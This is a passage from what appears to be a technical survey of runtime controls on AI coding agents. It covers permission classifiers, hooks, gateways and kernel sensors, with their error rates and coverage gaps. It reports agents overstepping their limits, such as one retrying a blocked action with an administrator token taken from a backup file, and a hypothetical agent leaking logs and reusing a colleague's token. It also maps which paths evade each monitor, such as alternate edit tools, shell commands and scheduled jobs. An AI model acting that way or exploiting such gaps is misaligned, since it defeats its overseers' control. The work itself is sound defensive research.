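| Refusal limits | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Asks the developer; most unattended runs continue | Ends the turn |

Codex's reviewer has a better chance of finding out where an identifier came from. If an earlier command listed the user's jobs, including "job abc123", the reviewer can check that list, provided the shortened transcript still contains it. It might also notice that the token in step 2 came from a colleague's configuration.

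But the reviewer may also read the planted web page, or the agent's claim that the user has already agreed. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tests found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands the user hadn't permitted. Neither design shows the checker the agent's hidden reasoning, so the checker can miss a harmful plan that appears only there if the action looks innocent.

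Anthropic's finding that more context made its classifier worse does not settle which design is better. It concerns one company's classifier, and Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions had only 52 examples when it published the results. But after Apollo Research attacked auto mode in a test, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, including the state of the repository. The source of the context probably matters as much as the amount. For example, the harness can report that there are uncommitted changes without passing on any text an attacker wrote.

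The refusal limits also work differently in practice. If the checker refused every sixth action it reviewed, any 50 reviews in Codex would contain at most nine refusals, so the agent would never reach the limit. In Claude Code, the same agent would reach the session limit at its 20th refusal. However, a long session in which the agent does nothing wrong may also reach that limit through occasional false alarms.

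### Sending the agent back with a correction

A check can also tell the agent what is wrong with a tool call and let it try again. AgentTrust, for example, can suggest `chmod 755` when an agent proposes `chmod 777`, which would let any user on the machine change the file. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system built around this idea.

The system runs three checks before each set of tool calls. One looks for missing or invalid arguments, another for a necessary tool that the agent has skipped, and a third for redundant or irrelevant calls. If a check finds a problem, the agent receives specific feedback, such as a note that the user ID is missing, and gets two chances to correct it. If both attempts fail, the system blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. A coding version might send back a deployment because the agent had not run the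 tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all three checks, although Naik and colleagues call them rule-based. The model receives the agent's full context, so it can trace where an identifier came from, but it is also exposed to any hostile text in that context.

The benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, contains 580 scenarios with simulated tools, in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, the tools return errors, incomplete data, planted instructions or other complications. Without the checks, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 (19.9%) and failed two of the 429 (0.5%). The checks raised the scores of all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt was less effective for every model and slightly lowered one model's score.

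These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about dangerous commands in coding. None of the six areas is software development, and many of the failures are ordinary mistakes, such as creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts. The 0.5% is also not a false-positive rate for individual actions, because a check could interrupt a correct call several times without affecting the figure if the agent still finished the task.

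The measurement also warrants caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results, although its grades matched human judgement in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the benchmark, though they tested the checks on a different one, LlamaIndex.

The design may also explain some of the 121 scenarios that still failed. Claude Opus 4.5 failed most often by omitting a necessary tool call. The checks run when the agent proposes a call, so they can flag an earlier omission at that point. But if the agent skips the last necessary call and writes its answer, there is no proposed action to check.

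## Which of an agent's actions each check can see

A check can evaluate an action only if the action passes through the point where the check runs, and people easily misjudge which actions do. Markus Eisele describes one such mistake in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026). He asked Bob Shell, IBM's coding agent, to change one part of a small web application and adjust its test. To keep the agent out of the application's configuration file, he wrote a hook to reject any edit outside two source folders.

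The agent made the change and the test passed, but when Eisele read the tool calls, he found that neither edit had gone through his hook. He had attached the hook to a tool named `write_file`, and the agent had used `apply_diff`, which patches files. Both edits were to permitted files, so they did no harm. But without reading the tool calls, he could not have told this session from one in which the hook had checked and allowed both edits.

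Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools. It now caught `apply_diff` but rejected a permitted edit, because the tool's arguments did not match the documented format. After fixing that, he made the hook resolve each path to its real location, since a link inside a permitted folder could point to the configuration file. Shell commands still run outside the hook, so the agent can overwrite the configuration file with a single command.

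Codex has similar gaps. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a hook that runs before a tool can intercept simple shell commands, file patches and MCP calls, but not web searches or some commands that go through a newer shell mechanism. OpenAI describes the hook as a guardrail "rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work with a different tool.

### Breadth and detail

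A check's breadth is how many kinds of action pass through it, and its detail is how much information it gets about each action. A check can be strong in one and weak in the other, and the best example is a check inside the operating system.

An ordinary program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Each request to the kernel is called a system call. A sensor in the kernel can therefore record almost everything an agent does on that machine, whichever tool it uses. On Linux, these sensors usually rely on eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

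However, a system call contains little information about the task. Toyoda and colleagues show that when an agent reads a file through a tool, a kernel sensor records only which process opened the file and which process started that one. The sensor also records the activity of every unrelated program on the machine.

A harness such as Codex can supply much more. Before a tool runs, Codex gives the hook the session ID, the working directory, the tool's name and arguments, and the location of the session transcript. The hook could use the transcript to look up what the user asked for, although OpenAI warns that the transcript's format may change. Hooks for sub-agents receive the parent's session ID, so that field alone does not show which of several sub-agents made a call.

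How much detail a check needs depends on the rule. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for runtime controls, separates actions that an organisation always forbids from actions whose acceptability depends on the session. A check can enforce a ban on deleting the production database without reading the conversation. But deleting some database records may be right if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. A kernel rule can stop a forbidden program from starting, but it has no access to the user's request.

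### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure breadth. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. These cover work inside the harness, programs the harness starts, direct network connections, calls to tool servers, delegation to other agents, jobs left for later, and a few exchanges that involve no tool call. They then worked out which of these paths would pass through a control at each of eight placements.

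A control may check a path or miss it. Something outside the control's policy may also prevent the path, such as a network rule that blocks all direct connections. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on how the organisation has set up its systems. The table counts the paths with each outcome for five placements.

| Placement | Checked | Depends on setup | Prevented | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
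| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Gateway that also carries local tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the other three placements, the one with no control misses every path. A policy engine inside the agent's process and a gateway combined with harness permissions both have the same counts as harness permissions alone.

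The only tools a kernel sensor is certain to miss are those that work entirely in the harness's memory, since they make no request that the sensor could record. Harness permissions cover these tools.

Five paths miss every placement below the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness process performs directly
- contact with a helper program on the same machine, which may pass the request on
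- jobs that the agent gives to a scheduler or similar service
- programs that keep running after the tool call has returned
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

For example, if the agent starts a background script that waits an hour and then uploads a file, a harness check can examine the command that starts the script. It can't examine the upload when it begins, because the harness receives no new tool call.

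The entry for direct file operations is more doubtful. Toyoda and colleagues mark this path as one that harness permissions miss, and give Claude Code's built-in Read, Write and Edit tools as examples. But Anthropic says Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before a tool runs, and applies its edit rules to every built-in tool that edits files. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes the same coverage. For Claude Code, harness permissions therefore seem to check six paths, which would leave four that only the kernel covers.

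A Claude Code rule that forbids reading `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, applies to the built-in tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat .env`. According to Anthropic, it does not cover a Python script that opens the file itself, or a command that searches the whole folder without naming the file. Claude Code's sandbox can stop both, because the operating system enforces it on shell commands and every program they start. But the University of Vermont notes that the sandbox's file rules do not govern the built-in Read tool. Protecting the file therefore requires both the rule and the sandbox.

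### What the guardscope runs found

To test their analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through real harnesses and controls. Seven are calls to remote or local tool servers, and the other eight write files, start programs, access credentials or connect directly to the network. The actions do not correspond one-to-one with the paths. They used no language model in the replay, so every run attempted the same actions.

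A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared its record with the control's own log. If Tracee recorded an action and the log had no decision about it, the action had bypassed the control. The researchers confirmed a logged refusal only if Tracee showed no sign that the action had taken effect.

The gateway for remote tool servers recorded decisions only about calls to those servers. When the researchers blocked direct network connections, two more actions failed, but the gateway made no decision about them. When the researchers also routed local tool servers through the gateway, it applied its policy to all seven tool calls.

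Harness permissions also checked the seven tool calls but not the other eight actions. Adding a gateway in front of the remote tool servers gave more detail about the calls both controls handled, but left the same eight actions unchecked.

The kernel-level control was ActPlane, an open-source program that enforces rules through eBPF. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type its hooks do not cover. The seven actions it checked were therefore among the eight that harness permissions had missed, though the researchers did not run the two controls together.

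ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked only seven actions, although a control at that level covers 13 of 15 paths in the design analysis. The analysis assumes that a control has a hook for every relevant event, and ActPlane does not. Even with more hooks, a call to a remote tool server would appear to the kernel as a network connection, without the tool's name or arguments. The call would count as checked, but without those details ActPlane could not enforce a rule such as "agents may open pull requests but not merge them."

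Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds detail but no coverage. Their runs support this for the actions they tested. Their design analysis is less convincing because it is inconsistent about two paths: tool calls nested inside other tools, and protocol requests other than tool calls. They say that whether a gateway working alone can check these depends on the setup, but they mark both as missed when the same gateway works alongside harness permissions. Turning on those permissions should not stop a gateway from checking requests it could otherwise check.

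A bigger limitation is that the runs tested only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, local tool calls, direct operations by the harness process and direct network connections. They did not test commands that a harness starts through its shell tool, probably one of the most common paths for a coding agent. The results for that path come from analysis alone, as do all the results marked as depending on setup.

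The tests also covered few products. The researchers ran every placement on only one harness, Pi. They ran a second, OpenClaw, only with the gateway for remote tool servers, and the counts were identical. They classified Claude Code's permission system from documentation. ActPlane failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions they tried, so an organisation that installed it without checking that it loaded could get no kernel-level coverage.

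"Checked" means only that an action crossed a point where a control could apply its policy. If the policy allows every upload, the upload in step 3 of the failed deployment counts as checked, but the log still reaches the paste site. A hook can also return the correct response and have no effect. For example, a pre-tool hook in Codex can return a response that asks for a person to approve the call. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex does not yet support this response, so it marks the hook as failed and continues with the call.

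### Kernel-level checks on coding work

ActPlane looks more useful in its designers' own test of coding tasks with many indirect commands. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*ActPlane*, 2026) took 38 rules, such as running the tests before committing a change, from the instruction files of real software projects. For each rule, a Codex agent produced two sessions that complied and three that broke it. The agent broke the rule openly through a tool call in one session, inside a script in another, and in the third by putting the forbidden action in a separate file that a harmless-looking command ran.

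ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three checks on tool calls (a language model, a set of text patterns, and a system that tracks how data moves between tools) each detected between 34% and 40%. They did about as well as ActPlane when the forbidden action was visible in the tool call, but they detected almost none of the violations behind harmless-looking commands, because the call didn't show the forbidden action.

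This is good evidence that indirect commands matter, but not that ActPlane would catch twice as many violations in everyday use. The test deliberately included indirect commands, and two of every three violations used one. ActPlane's advantage would be smaller if agents usually ran their commands directly. Detection rose to 94.7% after a language model saw the missed cases and revised the rules once, but the revised rules were tested on cases the model had already seen.

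ActPlane caused little slowdown. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's tool calls. The largest slowdown, 8.4%, came when compiling the Linux kernel, which starts programs and opens files far more often.

Kernel-level rules leave out much of what developers tell their agents. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 projects and found 1,361 rules about what an agent should or should not do. About 17% concern matters such as how the agent explains itself, which no system event would reveal, and 38% depend on the contents of files. The remaining 45% suit ActPlane. Most rules that involve system actions or file contents also require some knowledge of the project or task. For example, a kernel-level check can't enforce "Run the full test suite" until someone specifies the command.

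Checks can also miss actions inside other services. In a separate test on workplace tasks, the agent completed 106 unsafe actions without ActPlane and 28 with it. Some of these 28 were harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane is not designed to assess. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a service container, where ActPlane's hooks did not reach.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the kernel's record with the agent's conversation with its model. It captures model traffic on the agent's machine after decryption and matches it with kernel events using three clues: which program started which, whether an event came within a fraction of a second of the model's reply, and whether the reply and the system call contain the same file name, command or address. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

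In one trial of AgentSight, an agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a planted command. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and identified the attack. It added an average of 2.9% to the running time of three ordinary tasks. The method can work, but one staged attack can't show how many others it would miss or how often it would raise false alarms. AgentSight only observes, so it would not have stopped the transfer.

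To filter out unrelated activity, AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, so it may miss some of the agent's own work. For example, if the agent gives a job to the system's scheduler, the scheduler starts it later, outside the agent's process tree.

### The failed deployment at three checkpoints

Suppose the agent in the failed deployment does most of its work with built-in file tools and shell commands, but opens the pull request through a GitHub tool server behind a gateway. The organisation has attached a hook to every tool in the harness and runs a kernel sensor on the developer's machine. The table shows what the gateway, the hooks and the sensor would each record.

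| Step | Tool gateway | Harness hook | Kernel sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the logs and a web page | Nothing | Tool names, file path and web address | The log opening and a network connection |
| 2. Find and use the token | Nothing | The file path, then the command containing the token | The configuration file opening, a program starting and a connection |
| 3. Upload the error log | Nothing | The upload command | A program starting, the log opening and a connection to the paste site |
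| 4. Edit the deployment script | Nothing | The file path and the new text | A write to the script |
| 5. Open the pull request | User, tool name and arguments | Tool name, arguments and session ID | A connection to the gateway |
| 6. Reuse the token the next day | Nothing | A command containing the token, with a new session ID | A program starting and a connection |

The gateway records only one step in detail, and that step is harmless. The harness hook records the most useful information, partly because the agent acts openly. If the agent put the upload in a script called `collect_logs.py`, the hook would receive the script's text when the agent wrote it and a short command when the agent ran it. A hook that judged each call separately could easily allow both. The kernel sensor would still record the connection to the paste site.

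But the sensor would struggle to detect misuse of the token. Opening a configuration file and connecting to a company service are normal parts of a deployment, and nothing in those events shows that the token belongs to a colleague. The hook has the same limitation unless it can identify the token's owner.

None of the three would record the later effect of step 4 either, if the nightly deployment runs the edited script on a separate server.

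## Blocking: error rates, delay and what cannot be undone

A check that receives an action still has to judge it correctly and finish before the harness runs it. The main reason to check actions before they run is that some damage is permanent.

### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of an agent's actions have effects that nobody can undo.
2. Review after the fact comes later than those effects.
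3. Therefore, only a check before the action can prevent the harm.

Version control can undo some of the damage an agent does, but less than it may seem to. It stores earlier copies of committed files, so a developer can restore one that an agent has ruined. It does not protect uncommitted work, and an agent can also damage the stored history. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary clean-up command that removes temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

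If an agent posts an access token to a public site, the owner can stop further use by revoking it and issuing a new one, but this does not reverse anything an outsider has already done with the token. A review ten minutes later might prevent most of the damage, while a weekly review might prevent very little.

Leaked data, such as the error log in step 3 of the failed deployment, fits the premise best. Someone can delete the page from the paste site, but not the copies that other people have made. An organisation also can't replace its customer records the way it replaces a password.

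Wu, Chen and colleagues found the same difference when they tested YoloFS, a file system that tells the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. In 102 tasks, a tool deleted or overwrote a file without warning. The agent undid changes in 66 runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. On SABER, a broader set of tasks that includes credential leaks, 21.2% of YoloFS runs ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval system. Undo had no visible benefit there, though the gap is too small to show that it made things worse, especially since the two setups used different harnesses. Wu, Chen and colleagues say undo didn't help because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.

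The second premise fails when an action takes effect later. For example, code review can still catch the edited script in step 4 before it does harm.

The conclusion is also too strong, because an organisation can sometimes delay the point at which an effect becomes permanent. Wu, Chen and colleagues' own system, Caper, saves a snapshot of a container with no outside network access, then runs each shell command inside it. Caper records what the command did and uses a model to check whether those effects fit the user's request. If the check fails, Caper restores the snapshot. The command has already run by then, but nothing has left the container. This would not work for a command that has to change a remote system, such as a real deployment.

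If an organisation loses control of an action's effects immediately, it has to stop the action beforehand, either by assessing and blocking it or by making it impossible. But this need doesn't show that a check will recognise a dangerous action.

### Auto mode's error rates

Auto mode's accuracy now affects many developers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

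In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the classifier performed on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
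| Synthetic leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the share of missed dangerous actions on one test set and triples it on the other. Anthropic accepted this because auto mode is meant to let developers work without constant interruptions.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure but also the least certain. With only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same things, the miss rate on all overeager actions would be higher. The 5.7% is more precise, but it comes from generated attempts at one kind of harm.

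At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 tool calls were dangerous, the full classifier would block about eight of them and 40 harmless calls, so one blocked call in six would be dangerous. The first stage alone would block nine dangerous calls and about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents some 800 false alarms but lets about one more dangerous call through.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many real calls are dangerous. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, allows a rough estimate. When the agents had a neutral instruction file and no check on their actions, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. If a run averaged 100 calls and each crossing took one call, that would be about 7 dangerous calls in 10,000. The test included planted instructions, so ordinary work may be safer.

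The 0.4% may also understate the false-alarm rate among shell commands. Anthropic describes the 10,000 as tool calls and does not report how many reached the classifier. If half were file reads and other calls that skip the classifier, the rate among the rest would be 0.8%.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a rate of 0.4% per call, false alarms alone would produce that 10% in sessions of about 26 calls, so the figure doesn't show how many refusals were useful.

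### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

The classifier did far worse in an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the action's target, reach or risk was not. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. In clean-up tasks, agents sometimes found the usual command-line tool unavailable and instead edited a file that records the system's state. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in those tasks. Reviewing edits later is reasonable for source code, but less so for a file that another program reads and acts on immediately.

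The results for the other 160 actions are more troubling. The classifier examined all of them but blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so these rates do not represent everyday use, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. The result still fits Anthropic's finding that most misses come from misjudging consent, since an ambiguous request leaves it unclear what the user has consented to. Developers can make consent easier for the classifier to judge by naming the branch, server or folder they mean.

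Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a different weakness, which is that a command may not reveal the harm it will do. They ran auto mode inside Claude Code, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results concern auto mode's rules and design more than the product Anthropic sells. On SABER, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm. The rate was 62.7% in tasks where a project's own tool secretly damaged a file. When Caper replaced the classifier and the models stayed the same, those rates fell to 10.0% and 6.9%.

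The second comparison favours Caper, since its designers built those tasks around harm that appears only when the tool runs. SABER gives a better idea of the advantage on varied work, although Wu, Chen and colleagues ran each task only once.

### How well people do the same job

The main alternative to the classifier is a person approving each action. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in August. These rates alone do not prove the common explanation, approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99.9%.

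Anthropic's controlled study provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also became less careful as they worked. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

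The sample is large enough to rule out chance, but the setting was artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and knew less about the code. They may also have wanted to finish quickly and collect their pay. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many the classifier blocked. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product that did better.

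Other evidence suggests that careless approval is common in real work too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

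Developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who reviewed code carefully, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). This may be because they use agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency and length of use. Respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

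Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, less often let through destructive commands, access to secrets or personal data, and changes to production settings. This supports showing people the effect of an action as well as the command, though it does not prove that diffs make people more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. It warns tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since the user may be tired or trying to meet a deadline. A system that learned from those approvals could automatically allow actions that the user had accepted only out of fatigue.

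Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is compatible with its study, which measured people facing a long series of prompts, a very different task from examining, say, three production changes a day. No study here measured how well people review when they have so few changes to examine.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded the harm and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

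This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Developers chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. All the accounts had opted in to data use. The safety systems may also have flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, which would lower the share of serious ones even if their number stayed the same. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in either group.

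### Auto-review and tests with attackers

OpenAI's published figures, which look better than Anthropic's, measure different things. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. The remaining 0.9% resembles a false-positive rate, but it may include dangerous requests that inattentive users approved and Auto-review was right to refuse.

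OpenAI tested safety mainly on synthetic cases. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of the prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses were not serious enough to refuse. That may be true, but the 0.7% covers only the categories in which the reviewer did best.

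Auto-review caught 96.1% of the sessions in MonitoringBench, a set of harmful agent sessions. A session counted as caught if Auto-review would have refused any of its actions, so the figure does not show how often it would have intervened before the damage was done.

None of this shows that Auto-review is more accurate than auto mode, because OpenAI did not publish a miss rate for real overeager actions, and Anthropic's classifier has to judge many actions that Codex would keep inside its sandbox. The reduction in interruptions is clearer, since Codex with Auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than it does with manual approval.

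Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs that used the same attacks against auto mode and Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is a good result for Claude, but not much evidence for auto mode. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without any permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of those.

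The comparison has several other limits. The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, and both products used a browser connection supplied by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Repeating each scenario ten times shows that the outcome is consistent, but there were only 72 scenarios. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) welcomed auto mode as an improvement on constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation of the injection result.

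Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode were harder to stop. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making its changes. On the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version would miss nearly 8% of them. Apollo designed these attacks to fool the classifier, so neither the 7% nor the 8% applies to normal work.

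### Which rules a prior check can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies which rules even a perfect classifier cannot enforce if it has to answer before each action.

Suppose an agent must never send more than a set amount to one recipient in a day. It breaks this rule at the moment a payment takes the total over the limit. A check that keeps a running total can block that payment and allow all the earlier ones. A check can enforce "never push code after the user withdraws permission" in the same way.

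Suppose a rule requires every payment to be confirmed eventually. When the agent proposes a payment, the check can't determine whether confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment may leave it unconfirmed, while blocking it may stop an agent that would have complied.

Computer scientists call the first kind of rule a safety property. Any violation of such a rule is complete after a finite number of actions, and no later action can repair it. Ray proves that a prior check can enforce a rule without ever blocking a compliant agent only if the rule is a safety property and the check can determine from the actions so far whether the agent has broken it. The proof assumes that the check's information is accurate.

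Blocking can make a coding agent follow a rule like "run the tests before deploying", but not one like "eventually shut down every temporary server". An organisation can sometimes replace a rule like the second with a stricter one, such as "do not start a new server while an old one is running". Otherwise, it needs a later check for forgotten servers.

Real checks also make mistakes. Ray shows that the information available to a check sets the lowest possible false-positive rate for each miss rate, and that no combination of models using only that information can do better. Reducing both rates below this limit requires more information that helps distinguish actions that should be blocked from those that should be allowed.

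In Caper's tests, each task with a harmful tool had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the approving model read only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With a report of what the command had done, harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocking to 1.0% of the harmless twins.

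Giving the model more text did not always help, however, which matches Anthropic's experience with its classifier. When the model received only the report and the command, without the rest of the conversation, only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked none of the twins. But these tasks all involved destroyed files, and a model would often need the conversation to tell whether a user had asked for a deletion.

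Ray also gives a simple formula for estimating how misses accumulate. If calls are independent, a share *q* of them is dangerous, and the check misses a share *β* of the dangerous ones, the chance that at least one dangerous call gets through in *H* calls is 1 − (1 − *qβ*)<sup>*H*</sup>. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous on average and the check misses 17% of those, the chance is about 16% over a session of 1,000 calls.

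Calls are not independent when the agent reacts to a refusal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a run in which an agent tried to clear a calendar lock with every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The check refused all seven attempts, but each one was another chance for it to allow the action by mistake.

Ray measured this effect by running an agent on 389 tasks with and without a check. With the stricter check, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but five others succeeded only when it was present. With a more lenient check, 29 attacks newly failed and 22 newly succeeded. Error rates measured on recorded actions could not have predicted this, because the recordings don't include the agent's reactions to refusals.

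In a larger set of 949 runs, the stricter check cut successful attacks from 45 to four. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The runs used small models on office-style tasks, so the numbers probably do not carry over to Claude Code or Codex. Still, if a vendor reports only how many attacks its check stopped, the check could be blocking nearly everything.

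Guaranteeing a low miss rate also requires many known violations. Ray used a statistical method that sets the blocking threshold from these examples. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, all 23 models he tested had to block everything. This was partly because the method needs at least 19 violations to allow anything at that level, and Ray had only 35 and used half of them to set each threshold. A 1% guarantee would require at least 99. Even then, the guarantee would not cover attackers who adapt to the check. In one test, an attack raised the miss rates of eight of 11 models by 20 to 60 percentage points.

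### The cost of checking every call

Checking each command before it runs makes the agent wait. Caper's approving model took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the sandbox added about half a second when it allowed the command. For a task with 300 commands, that is roughly 18 minutes. The model took about as long without the report of effects, so most of the delay came from the model call itself. Auto mode's quick first stage and Codex's sandbox both reduce this delay.

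*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes small guardrail models that read the whole record of an agent's work once, just before the agent delivers its final reply. If the model classifies the record as unsafe, the system withholds the reply. The check runs at this point because checking dozens or hundreds of calls in turn would be slow, and because most agent programs offer a place to attach it there.

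The larger of the two models tested starts responding within about 0.3 seconds, but it writes several hundred tokens of analysis before giving a verdict. Based on the published speeds, the whole check takes about 8 to 11 seconds. That is a short wait at the end of a long task, but running the check after each of 100 calls would add roughly 15 minutes.

The larger model reduced unsafe replies from 9 to 3 out of 16 on one benchmark, from 109 to 70 out of 260 on another, and from 33 to 15 out of 35 on a third. An older model, Llama Guard 3, did slightly better on the third and made no difference on the second. The main results do not include a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless replies the system would withhold.

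More importantly, these tests included only harm in the final reply, such as revealing a secret or private instructions. For the third benchmark, the designers kept just 35 cases because many of the original attacks did their damage earlier, through the agent's actions. In the failed deployment, a check before the final reply could keep the colleague's token out of the agent's message to the developer, but by then the error log would already be on the paste site.

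## Review of the finished code

In the failed deployment, the edited script in step 4 is the one harmful step that code review can still stop.

### What a reviewer receives

A pull request contains the diff, a title and description, and the commits, or saved versions, that make up the change. A human reviewer can usually also open the rest of the repository and see the results of automated tests, and may have a link to the original task. Some automated reviewers receive only the diff, while others can search the whole repository and run the code.

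None of this shows the commands the agent ran or the data it read, and the diff contains only the net result. If the agent wrote a good fix and then replaced it with a worse one, the reviewer would see only the worse one, unless the agent had committed the good one. In the failed deployment, the reviewer would find a script that skips a check, but no sign of the colleague's token or the upload.

Even the skipped check is ambiguous without the conversation, since the developer might have asked for its removal. The description may not settle this if the agent wrote it too. Reviewers seem to be aware of the problem. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most had less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests and paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent. But they reported much the same range of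 checks as for human-written code, so it is unclear how much their lower trust changes the way they review.

### The merge as a blocking point

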